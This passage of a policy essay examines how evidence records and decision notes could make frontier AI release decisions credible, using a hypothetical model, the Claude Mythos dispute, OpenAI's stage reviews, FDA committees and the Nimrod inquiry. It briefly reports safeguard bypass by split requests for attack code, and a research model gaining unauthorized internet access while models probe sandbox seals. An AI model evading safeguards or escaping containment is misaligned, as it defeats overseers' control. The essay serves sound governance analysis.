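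Her objection is stronger for some claims than for others. A clearinghouse could already assign a team to make 299 attempts on Heron 1.0, because two teams would broadly agree on how to count a success. It could not yet give an evaluator a comparable procedure for Anthropic's claim that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely. For claims like that, assigning two or three evaluators and publishing their disagreements would be more informative than certifying a single answer.

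## Linking the record to the decision and publishing it

Even when two evaluators disagree about Heron 1.0, Northgate still has to release the model, restrict it or wait. The decision note recording this choice must be short so that a reader can find the reasons for a release without reading several hundred entries.

### Filling in a decision note

A complete file of evidence can still leave later readers guessing which findings mattered and what the decision-maker did about the ones that conflicted. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating AI agents used in drug development, includes a ten-part template for recording this step. Most of the team works at AstraZeneca, Nvidia or the research company IQVIA. Northgate could adapt the template to Heron 1.0 like this:

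| Part of the template | Northgate's entry |
|---|---|
| Disposition | Northgate may offer Heron 1.0 to at most 40 vetted customers, through its own servers. It may not open the model to the public or publish the weights. |
| Decision claims | (a) Northgate knows who every customer is. (b) It closes any account that keeps seeking attack code within an hour. |
| Decision-critical evidence | An outside audit of the identity checks; six unannounced drills |
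| Adverse or conflicting evidence | The security firm got attack code in 2 of 50 attempts with split requests, which is why the public has no access. The first drill took 70 minutes. Northgate added a night shift, and the next five took under an hour. |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Split requests may succeed anywhere from 0.5% to 14% of the time. Northgate assumes that customers do not share logins. |
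| Conditions | Staff watch for misuse day and night. |
| Residual risk | A vetted customer's employee could get attack code and use it within the hour. Northgate accepts this because it could trace the account. |
| Validity envelope | Version 1.0 with the safeguards of 20 April, identified by their hashes, until 4 August |
| Reasons to reopen | Any change to the model or safeguards; a drill that takes over an hour; a customer's login on sale |
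| Provenance | 6 May. The safety director signs. The product director dissents: split requests are too rare to justify keeping the public out. |

The second row contains only claims that must be true for the decision to stand. Claim 7, the contested claim about attack code, is not in the row, which shows that a contested claim need not block a narrower release. To decide whether a claim belongs in this row, the director can ask whether the release would still be acceptable if the claim were false.

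The note also makes thin evidence easy to find. Claim (b) depends on the five drills run since Northgate added the night shift. At 95% confidence, five successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 45%. A reader who noticed this could reasonably ask for more drills before the fortieth customer joins.

Burugupalli and colleagues would revise the note only when the decision changes, and would keep each old version. Otherwise Northgate could add a reassuring test from July to the record of a decision it made in May. The template has no row for options the decision-maker rejected. Northgate should add one, because a reader cannot judge a restriction without knowing whether anyone considered a milder one. Burugupalli's team has also not yet shown that two assessors using the framework would reach the same result.

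The person who signs a release decision may not be the one who knows most about the risk. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A decision note for such a company should include the recommendation as well as the decision, so that readers can tell whether the leadership overruled its own experts.

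A signed note can also become evidence against the company. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients after the November elections, predicts more congressional oversight and enforcement. It recommends that companies think carefully before making voluntary commitments and check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Some lawyers will conclude that a decision note should be as vague as possible, which would also make it harder for a company to prove that it knew about a risk and took it seriously.

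### Writing the note before the choice

A note signed after Northgate has announced the launch can only justify it. Signing the note before the announcement is not enough either. Burugupalli and colleagues consider human oversight effective only when reviewers have enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. A safety director who first sees the evidence an hour before a launch has the authority to refuse but little chance to use it. The note should therefore give the time the signatory received the record and the time of any public announcement.

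It can also be unclear which decision the record must come before, because a model usually passes from researchers to the company's other staff, then to a few partners, and only later to the public. A dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how much can depend on which step counts.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing severe risks, required it to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its latest risk report. The requirement applied when Anthropic publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, or when it determined that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of the public models. Anthropic then had 30 days to publish.

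Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. The company then gave it to a small group of customers, and published its risk discussion on 7 April, the day it announced the model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic probably broke the rule on public deployment and may have broken the 30-day rule.

The first charge depends on the meaning of "public". Anthropic's launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and by 7 April many of them had been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic's system card cited the public-deployment rule to explain the risk discussion, although the general public still had no access. The post argues that if access for about 40 further organizations was a public deployment, earlier access for the launch partners must have been one too.

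One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that any member of the public can use the model, so the duty had not arisen. On this view, the passage in the system card might be left over from an earlier card or a plan for a wider release. Another commenter was impatient with this defence and wanted Anthropic to stop making ambiguous commitments. The comments include no official reply from the company.

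The charge that Anthropic missed the 30-day deadline is weaker. The discussion came 42 days after the first internal use, but the 30 days began only when Anthropic "determined" that the model was in scope, and the policy didn't say how soon it had to do that. Anthropic judged one category of risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not be a significant increase. The post's author consulted Claude Opus 4.6, which found a strong case that the rule applied, but the author was less sure.

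Anthropic's own system card supports the first charge, because the company applied the rule to a release that was not open to everyone. Both disputes would have been easy to settle if the deadlines had run from events with clear dates, such as first use by staff and first use by an outsider. The post's author doubts that the delay mattered much for catastrophic risk, but thinks a company that struggles with an easy checklist will probably struggle with harder judgements.

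OpenAI has since attached its reviews to the steps themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training through rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The controls differ by stage:

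| Stage | Main controls |
|---|---|
| Research | Models train in sealed environments without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the seals. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. |
| Use by staff | OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. |
| Release | Safeguards address misuse and misalignment on a large scale. |

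These rules followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. After the incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. A move from one stage to the next is easier to date than a "determination", so OpenAI's rule leaves less room for disputes like the one over Mythos. Outsiders still cannot confirm that a safety case came before the move unless OpenAI publishes the case, or at least publishes its hash on the day someone signs it.

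### When the model or the evidence changes

Suppose that Northgate replaces Heron's safety classifier in June and calls the result Heron 1.1. Repeating every test would waste weeks, but repeating none would leave the new classifier unchecked. Burugupalli and colleagues suggest asking four questions about each old result. Did the test concern the same use? Did it cover the same configuration? Has anything relevant changed since? Which claim does it support? For Heron 1.1, the answers might be:

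| Old evidence | After the change of classifier |
|---|---|
| Audit of the identity checks | Holds, because the audit did not involve the model |
| Test of Heron's abilities with the safeguards off | Holds, because the weights are the same |
| Attempts to get attack code past the safeguards | Expires, though Northgate can reuse the prompts |
| Drills on closing accounts | Seems to hold, but expires if the old classifier sent the alerts that staff responded to |

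The drills are the dangerous case because nobody would think of the classifier as part of a staff test. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, measured how often developers overlook such a dependency. They studied 714 public projects that use Data Version Control, a tool that reruns a step, such as training or testing, only when one of its listed inputs has changed. They replayed 38,083 recorded changes to see which old results the tool would reuse.

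Reusing earlier results avoided 83.4% of the runs. But in 3.3% of the changes, an incomplete list of inputs led the tool to keep at least one old result after the code or settings behind it had changed. This happened in 31% of the projects. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla checked 40 of these cases by hand and confirmed the missing input in 36. Evaluations, whose results are the evidence for a release, were the steps most at risk.

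When software automatically added all imported code to each step's list, the share of changes with a stale result fell to 0.4%, and reusing results still avoided 81.6% of the runs. The more cautious rule of rerunning everything after any unexplained change avoided only 45.3%. These figures come from public projects, which may be less carefully kept than a frontier developer's. A stale result can still be correct if the change didn't affect it.

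Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also designed a release gate, an automatic check that accepts an old result only under these conditions:

1. Someone with authority to run that check signed the result.
2. The rules for the check are the same as they were then.
3. The intended use, the setting and the level of risk are the same.
4. Every listed input has the same hash as before.
5. The result is not too old.
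6. The system passed.

They tested the gate against nine manipulations and faults, such as evidence copied from another deployment, and it stopped eight. A second gate checked signatures but not who had made them or which version they covered, and it stopped three. A third trusted the software that chose which tests to run, and it stopped one. An input missing from the list got past all three gates, so even a very strict gate cannot compensate for an incomplete list.

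Random repeats can catch some of these omissions. If a developer reruns a random fraction ρ of its reused checks at each release, a faulty list that matters in n releases goes undetected with probability (1 − ρ)^n. If ρ is 10%, that probability is 59% after five releases and 12% after twenty. This works for software that changes every day, but a company that releases four models a year would take five years to reach twenty releases.

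New evidence can also reopen a decision when the model has not changed. OpenAI first said that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. After more tests, it reported in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The new designation required stronger safeguards. A note signed after the first assessment should therefore have listed a "Critical" result as a reason to reopen the decision, so that nobody had to argue later about whether the finding was serious enough.

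### What the law requires in December 2026

No major AI law yet requires a public decision note that includes dissents, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must give the EU's AI Office a model report by the time they put one of the most capable models on the European market. In the report, they explain why the risks are acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail, and how they decided to go ahead. The public gets at most a summary. The companies must update the full report when they have grounds to think the reasoning no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models.

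California relies more on publication. Its law SB 53 has applied to frontier developers since 1 January 2026. As TensorFeed summarizes it, the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework. They must also release a report with each new frontier model, summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. They also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which would cover cases like the early use of Mythos Preview.

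| Rule | Status | What the developer provides | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; the AI Act behind it is binding | A model report to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A published framework and a report with each release | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Documents much like California's | 72 hours |

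A company can meet several of these duties with one set of documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the Californian and European rules, as well as some internal uses where a model might evade human oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must review the framework at least once a year and update it when a model's capabilities change materially.

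Federal law may soon go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If either passes, a decision note will matter more, because both the regulator and the developer will have to explain their choices.

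### Keeping part of the record secret

Some evidence should stay in a restricted annex, but a good reason to withhold one detail is seldom a good reason to withhold the whole entry. In most cases the compiler can still publish the claim, the method, the reviewer's verdict and the reason for the gap:

| Reason for secrecy | What goes in the annex | What the public record can still include |
|---|---|---|
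| The detail would help an attacker | Working prompts and attack code | The type of flaw, the number of attempts and the success rate |
| Developers could train a model to pass the test | The test questions | The ability that the test measures and the scoring method |
| The detail is a trade secret | Training methods and source code | The claim that depends on them, and who has checked it |
| The detail would expose an intelligence source | How an agency learned of a threat | Which model the threat concerns, and whether a cleared reviewer found the evidence credible |

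Under SB 53, a developer may redact its reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but not to avoid embarrassment. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years so that an investigator can later check whether the stated reason was the real one.

People outside the company also need to read an annex, as METR did with Anthropic's redacted evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules that cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and when they may publish.

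The US government has kept far more secret. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter that led to the Fable 5 shutdown, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

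The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to covered models and help choose the "trusted partners" who get them next. Under the order's text, this access can last up to 30 days before the models go to trusted partners, so the public might wait considerably longer. Press reports describe it simply as up to 30 days before release. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence, but after the June shutdown a developer might still hesitate to refuse to take part.

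The order classifies the benchmark but does not designate the framework as secret. The White House still declined to publish the framework when it was finished at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies in the process would get the details, and those not invited to that week's meetings did not know what the framework contained. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

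The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and who can use them, without congressional oversight. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that the complaint calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The government soon handed over 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they disclosed almost nothing beyond the names of two officials who took part.

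The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government refused that too, despite the September agreement, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of the letter and the index that came with it:

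| Records withheld | Pages | The government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; confidential advice within government |
| A May draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

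Officials said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that they could not release even part of any record. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November.

The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the 28 messages. A list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would help anyone who wanted to steal it, and the names came from companies' confidential customer lists. Secrecy for the benchmark also makes sense, since a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it.

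The case for withholding the framework is weaker. The executive order already discloses what several parts of the framework should cover, including confidentiality and the choice of partners, so it is hard to believe that no sentence in its seven pages is safe to release. The official's remark in August is also hard to reconcile with the national security claim in October, though officials may have classified some of the text. A judge could settle this by reading the document in private.

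Secrecy has drawbacks even if the officials are acting in good faith. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that it is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for mistakes that more openness would prevent. If few people can see a benchmark, errors in it may go unnoticed. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still don't know, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Officials could answer that question without revealing any of the benchmark.

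The index shows how much a government can safely disclose even when it refuses a request. It told the public the framework's date and length, and revealed that officials had been clearing partners since 25 June, more than a month before they finished the rules. The government could also publish the number of models it has reviewed, how long each review took, how developers can contest a decision, and a short statement of reasons for each restriction.

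Officials could prove that they had not moved a secret threshold to suit a particular company. They would write the threshold in a file, add a long random number, and publish the file's hash before testing any model. Without the random number, anyone could discover the threshold by hashing every plausible value until one matched. Later, a cleared reviewer or a congressional committee could open the file, recalculate the hash and confirm that officials had applied the original threshold.

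## Whether records make release decisions more credible

Officials can use a published hash to prove that they kept to their original threshold. But the threshold may still be bad, and people who distrust the officials may ignore the proof. These are separate problems because a "credible" decision can mean one that deserves belief or one that people believe. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a similar distinction between trustworthiness and trust in her 2002 Reith Lectures.

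A record can increase trust in a release decision without giving people better reasons for that trust, and it can also do the reverse. If Northgate published 200 polished pages on Heron 1.0 and left out the security firm's test, more customers might trust the release, but the model would be no safer. If Northgate included the test, with its 2 successes in 50 attempts, some customers would trust the company less, but they would have better reasons for whatever trust remained. A record that makes people doubt a badly supported decision has worked, so a survey of public trust cannot show on its own whether records are useful.

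### The April 2026 restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public, citing its "large increase in capabilities" in the system card. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. One flaw it found had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to selected organizations so that they could fix their software before other developers built similar models.

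Within about ten days of the news, German banks were consulting the authorities and the Bank of England had stepped up its testing of AI risks, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* (2026). Anthropic's own page gave two versions of the most repeated claim. In the first, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, "including some in every major operating system and web browser". Further down, the company wrote that it had found thousands of unknown flaws "in every major operating system and every major web browser", along with other software. A hurried reader could take the second version to mean that each system had thousands of flaws.

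Outsiders had little to check these claims against. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but Schneier and Lie wanted to know how often the model raised false alarms. For unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only hashes of the details, which could not show how many other findings were wrong.

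Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of "thousands" relied on only 198 manual reviews. If Anthropic had picked the 198 at random, the 89% would be accurate to within about five percentage points, so the size of the sample matters less than whether it was typical. In a May update, Anthropic reported on 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical and that assessors, mostly from six outside firms, had since examined. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved the rating. The drop from 89% to 62% is too large to be chance, so either the flaws or the way people judged them must have been different. Even at the lower rate, the 6,202 flaws that the model had rated high or critical in open-source software would still include nearly 3,900 serious ones, which supports the claim of "thousands".

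Without fuller evidence, commentators reached opposite conclusions. Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that he felt "we were played". After the May update, Schneier accused the press in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* of repeating the company's claims uncritically, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Critics had called a video by the podcast host Rob Wiblin alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he said he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities.

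The best independent evidence in April came from Britain's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's cybersecurity agency, also stressed how weak the test's defenses were.

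### What Epoch AI confirmed and left unclear

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) came out on 11 June, the day before the government's letter about Fable 5. The research group gathered all the public evidence it could find and distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit, which is code that uses a known flaw to do something unauthorized. Anthropic had announced the two abilities together.

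For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The review also explained why informed people had disagreed. Testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview. The early one was about as good as GPT-5.5, but the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several older tests, which hid the difference between them. Some sceptics had therefore been right about the version and tests they were looking at.

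The evidence on finding flaws was much weaker, because no suitable benchmark existed. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws on public lists was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people were searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

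One difficult test was curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose developers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five flaws. The developers confirmed one, of low severity, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the new model did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI counted the other four reports as false positives, but the maintainer's blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026), listed three false positives and one ordinary bug. Anyone compiling a record from Epoch AI's review alone would have copied this small error. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

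These findings support Anthropic's decision to hold the model back, because attackers need exploits to turn flaws into attacks. They give less support to the idea that no earlier model could find such flaws. The decision therefore deserved more trust in April than outsiders had reason to give it, and they learned this only two months later. In October, Anthropic widened access by opening its most capable models to qualifying security professionals through three tiers, although Schneier had also asked for independent audits and mandatory publication of overall performance figures.

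OpenAI had faced similar doubts in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to produce disinformation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Digital Citizen's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) says that many critics thought the restriction overcautious. OpenAI's finding is consistent with both their view and the view that the delay gave people time to prepare.

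### How often the US drug regulator follows its advisers

Older institutions offer better evidence because they have made many decisions in public. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask a committee of outside experts to discuss a drug and vote on it, with both FDA staff and the company presenting their analyses. The FDA does not have to follow the vote.

The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' votes. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 committee meetings held from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's later action matched the vote in 262 of the 298 cases they could compare, or 88%. An earlier study of 376 voting meetings, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), found that the FDA departed from 22% of recommendations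 between 2008 and 2015.

The studies seem to disagree about the direction. In the earlier one, the FDA was stricter than its advisers in 75% of the disagreements. Daval and colleagues found that it was more often the more lenient side. Most of the conflict disappears once one looks at when they measured the outcome. The earlier researchers stopped after a year, while Daval and colleagues also followed new drugs until November 2022:

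| Disagreement over a new drug | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The committee voted yes, but the FDA had not approved the drug | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| The committee voted no, but the FDA had approved the drug | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

When the FDA approved a drug that its advisers had voted against, the approval came a median of 700 days after the vote, often long enough for new evidence to appear. Many of these approvals may therefore not have overruled the advisers. But the FDA seldom called the committee back to review the new evidence, so the public usually could not learn whether the advisers had changed their minds.

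The FDA looks less cautious about drugs already on sale. RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree* reports that the agency departed from 13 of 27 recommendations on safety measures, and that in 12 of those cases its actions within a year fell short of what the committee wanted. Delay could explain both patterns, because an agency that acts slowly will look strict about new drugs and lenient about new warnings.

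High agreement does not prove that the committees improve decisions. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may persuade the FDA, may predict what it already intends to do, or may sit on committees that the agency arranged to get the answer it wanted. In the earlier study, media coverage was not associated with whether the FDA departed from its advisers' recommendations. That is only weak evidence that a formal process protects officials from press pressure, because coverage may have influenced the advisers too.

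The FDA has recently used its advisory committees much less. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports an investment bank's count, in which the FDA went against three of seven committee votes in 2025. It had gone against 16% of votes in the previous five years. Seven votes are too few to establish that the rate has changed, since three or more disagreements would occur about 9% of the time at the old rate.

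*As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a private press conference in March at which a senior official anonymously criticized a company's treatment for Huntington's disease. The official called advisory committees slow and costly. The FDA has also begun publishing its rejection letters, which give its reasons. Letters and meetings both help readers check a decision, but Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, says in KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* that a letter explains a finished decision, whereas a meeting lets outsiders contribute before the agency makes one.

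### A safety case that missed a fatal hazard

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the inquiry, explained that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, with the research company QinetiQ as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). The work took nearly four years, ended in March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". His executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod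 Xv230*, concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

The people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway", so they treated the safety case as a document to finish. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and that QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE's reports. The labels were accurate, but they did no good because nobody with authority asked what they meant before accepting the document. For 18 months, the aircraft's safety was credible in the first sense to anyone who knew only that the safety case existed and had an independent adviser, though it had never been credible in the second sense.

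### Kantrowitz's science court

The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution for producing trustworthy technical findings. In *Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment* (1967), he argued that governments should separate the scientific part of a dispute from the political part and have scientists argue the scientific part before impartial judges. A presidential advisory task force that he chaired published a detailed plan for this "science court" in 1976.

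The procedure resembled a neutral claim-by-claim record. Each side would appoint a case manager to list the factual statements that mattered, and the other side could accept or challenge each one. Accepted statements would be treated as agreed. If the two sides could not agree on a narrower wording for a challenged statement, they would argue it, with cross-examination, before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields. The panel would then publish its findings without recommending a policy.

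The federal government never ran the trial the task force wanted. Critics such as the physicist Barry Casper doubted that anyone could separate facts from values cleanly, and worried that the judges' opinion would influence the political decision too much. Someone has to choose which facts the court considers, and that choice can favour one side before the hearing begins.

In 1977, Minnesota Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court to settle a conflict over a high-voltage power line that farmers did not want on their land. Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone described the attempt in *The Science Court on Trial in Minnesota* (1978). A hearing on health and safety would have left out much of what angered the farmers, including whether the region needed the line and why it had to cross their fields. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the court never met.

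### Experiments on openness and trust

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) states as a principle that greater transparency can advance public trust. Experiments in other fields suggest that it sometimes does, depending on what people learn and who tells them.

Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*, ran three similar experiments in the Netherlands and three in South Korea. Openness had little effect on trust and sometimes reduced it, especially in South Korea. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2014) got a more encouraging result in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, using fictional accounts of decisions in schools. People accepted a procedure more readily when the decision-makers carefully explained their reasons afterwards, even if they had met in private. Opening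 the meeting increased acceptance more than these explanations did only when the participants debated in a nearly ideal way.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers who saw a numerical range trusted the figure and its source only slightly less than readers who saw a single number. Vague verbal warnings reduced trust more. A release board therefore seems to have little reason to hide a range such as 0.5% to 14% for fear of losing public trust.

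Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Noting a conflict of interest in an evidence record is therefore a poor substitute for a second test by someone without the conflict.

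The coin experiment is the most relevant of the four because the researchers knew the right answer and could check whether disclosure brought people closer to it. The other three measured trust or acceptance, but not whether it was justified. None of the four involved a dangerous technology, a company with billions of dollars at stake or an organized opposition, so their results may not apply to a dispute like the one about Mythos.

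### Five conditions, tested against the cases

People who propose evidence records usually ask for some version of five conditions. The three cases with a finished decision met them to different degrees:

| Condition | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | FDA committees | Nimrod safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone fixes the question beforehand | Partly: Anthropic wanted better safeguards first, but named no measurable standard | Yes, though the FDA writes the question | In form only: people assumed the answer |
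| The record includes opposing evidence | Partly: no overall rate of false alarms | Yes, from the company, FDA staff and the public | No: it missed the key dangers |
| Reviewers are free to dissent | Yes: the AI Security Institute published the limits of its test | Yes, by public vote | In principle, but the adviser did not do the work |
| The decision-maker has to give reasons | Anthropic chose to | The vote puts pressure on the FDA to explain a departure | Acceptance did not depend on resolving open hazards |
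| The record is ready in time | No: most independent evidence came later | Yes, when the FDA calls a meeting | Yes, 18 months before the fire |

A fixed question helps little if the answer doesn't affect the decision. Some FDA committees voted that approval of a drug should wait for the results of a clinical trial. The agency approved two of these drugs, the cancer treatments selinexor and olaparib, before the results arrived. The votes were still useful because they let anyone see that the FDA had not waited.

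AI developers rarely make their intentions that clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so clearer commitments were possible. The scores cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did, and some companies have since revised their policies.

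Leaving out opposing evidence did the most damage in the Mythos case. Supporters and critics spent weeks arguing about whether the examples were typical. A table of all the model's reports, true and false, would largely have answered that question. The argument narrowed once Epoch AI put the favourable and unfavourable results side by side.

The Nimrod case is the main warning about independent review. QinetiQ was a separate organization with the expertise to object, so it would have met a checklist requirement for an independent reviewer. An accurate list of the steps QinetiQ had completed would have shown that its review was incomplete. Reviewers also need to be able to decline to give a verdict if they have not seen enough evidence.

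The best example of the duty to give reasons is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved despite an almost unanimous vote against it by its advisory committee. Daval and colleagues cite the reaction as evidence that an agency can harm its reputation by overruling its advisers without adequate justification. The committee could not stop the approval, but its public vote made a weak explanation much easier to recognize. BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* notes that critics who think the agency got an approval wrong can often go back to the committee's transcript.

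These cases differ in too many ways to show how much each condition contributes, but they suggest that honest counter-evidence and proper examination matter more than starting the record early. Epoch AI's record came late but included honest counter-evidence, and it still improved later judgements. The Nimrod's operators had an early record, but nobody had examined it properly and it gave them false confidence.

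### Objections and replies

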